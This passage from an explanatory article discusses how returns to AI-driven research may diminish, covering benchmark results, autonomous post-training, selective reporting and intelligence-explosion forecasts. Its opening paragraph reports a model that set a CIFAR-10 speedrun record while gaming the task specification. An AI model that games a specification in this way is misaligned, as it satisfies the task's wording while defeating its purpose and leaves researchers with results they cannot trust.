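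On a narrower task, a model beat the human record for the fastest training of a neural network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using one graphics chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that the model, Claude Fable 5, achieved the best result but also gamed the specification, which means it satisfied the wording of the task while defeating its purpose. A quick numerical test therefore helps AI research only if the AI cannot cheat on it.

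The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a case closer to self-improvement. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. An intelligence explosion would require a model to produce a better successor, however, and a large model that trains a smaller one has not done that. Anthropic had said in June that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help, though it thought this could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

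None of these cases shows how results change as effort grows. The Navier–Stokes proof shows only that 100 agent-years were enough. A tenth of that might have been enough too, and one success can't show what ten times as much would have achieved. The true effort may also have been larger. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI started on the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague had been using. OpenAI denies this.

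A failure gives a lower bound on the budget needed. Epoch AI's test shows that a few thousand dollars of experiments were not enough for those two models to match the human method. It does not show whether ten times the budget would have raised the 15% result to 20% or to 100%. The models differed in more than ability, so the gap between their 15% and 2% results does not measure the return to a smarter researcher.

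Selective reporting makes it even harder to combine such cases, because a company is more likely to announce a solved Millennium problem than ten failed attempts at others. To measure returns, researchers would have to run one system on the same set of unsolved problems with budgets that increase, say, tenfold each time. They would also need several runs at each budget, because luck can matter as much as effort, as it did in the search through 414 solver designs.

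### How current forecasts treat diminishing returns

Forecasters of AI-driven progress now generally accept that research gets harder, but they disagree about how much that matters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that the trend will apply to AI research too, and says it is plausible that any field eventually slows because further progress takes too many resources. But it argues that with hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers, this effect might be "only a minor friction". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years.

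A very large workforce can produce a burst of progress even if returns diminish steeply. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and has accumulated 20,000 researcher-years of work. With an r of 0.5, another year of work makes its technology about 2.5% more efficient. If AI then adds the equivalent of a million researchers, efficiency rises about sevenfold in the first year, 41% in the second and 22% in the third.

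In this example, progress becomes far faster than before, as the forecasters predict, and then slows down, as their critics predict. The example overstates progress in the first year, because a million researchers working at once would duplicate much of one another's work and compete for computers to run their experiments. But it also leaves out any further growth in the number or quality of the artificial researchers, which could make the burst last longer.
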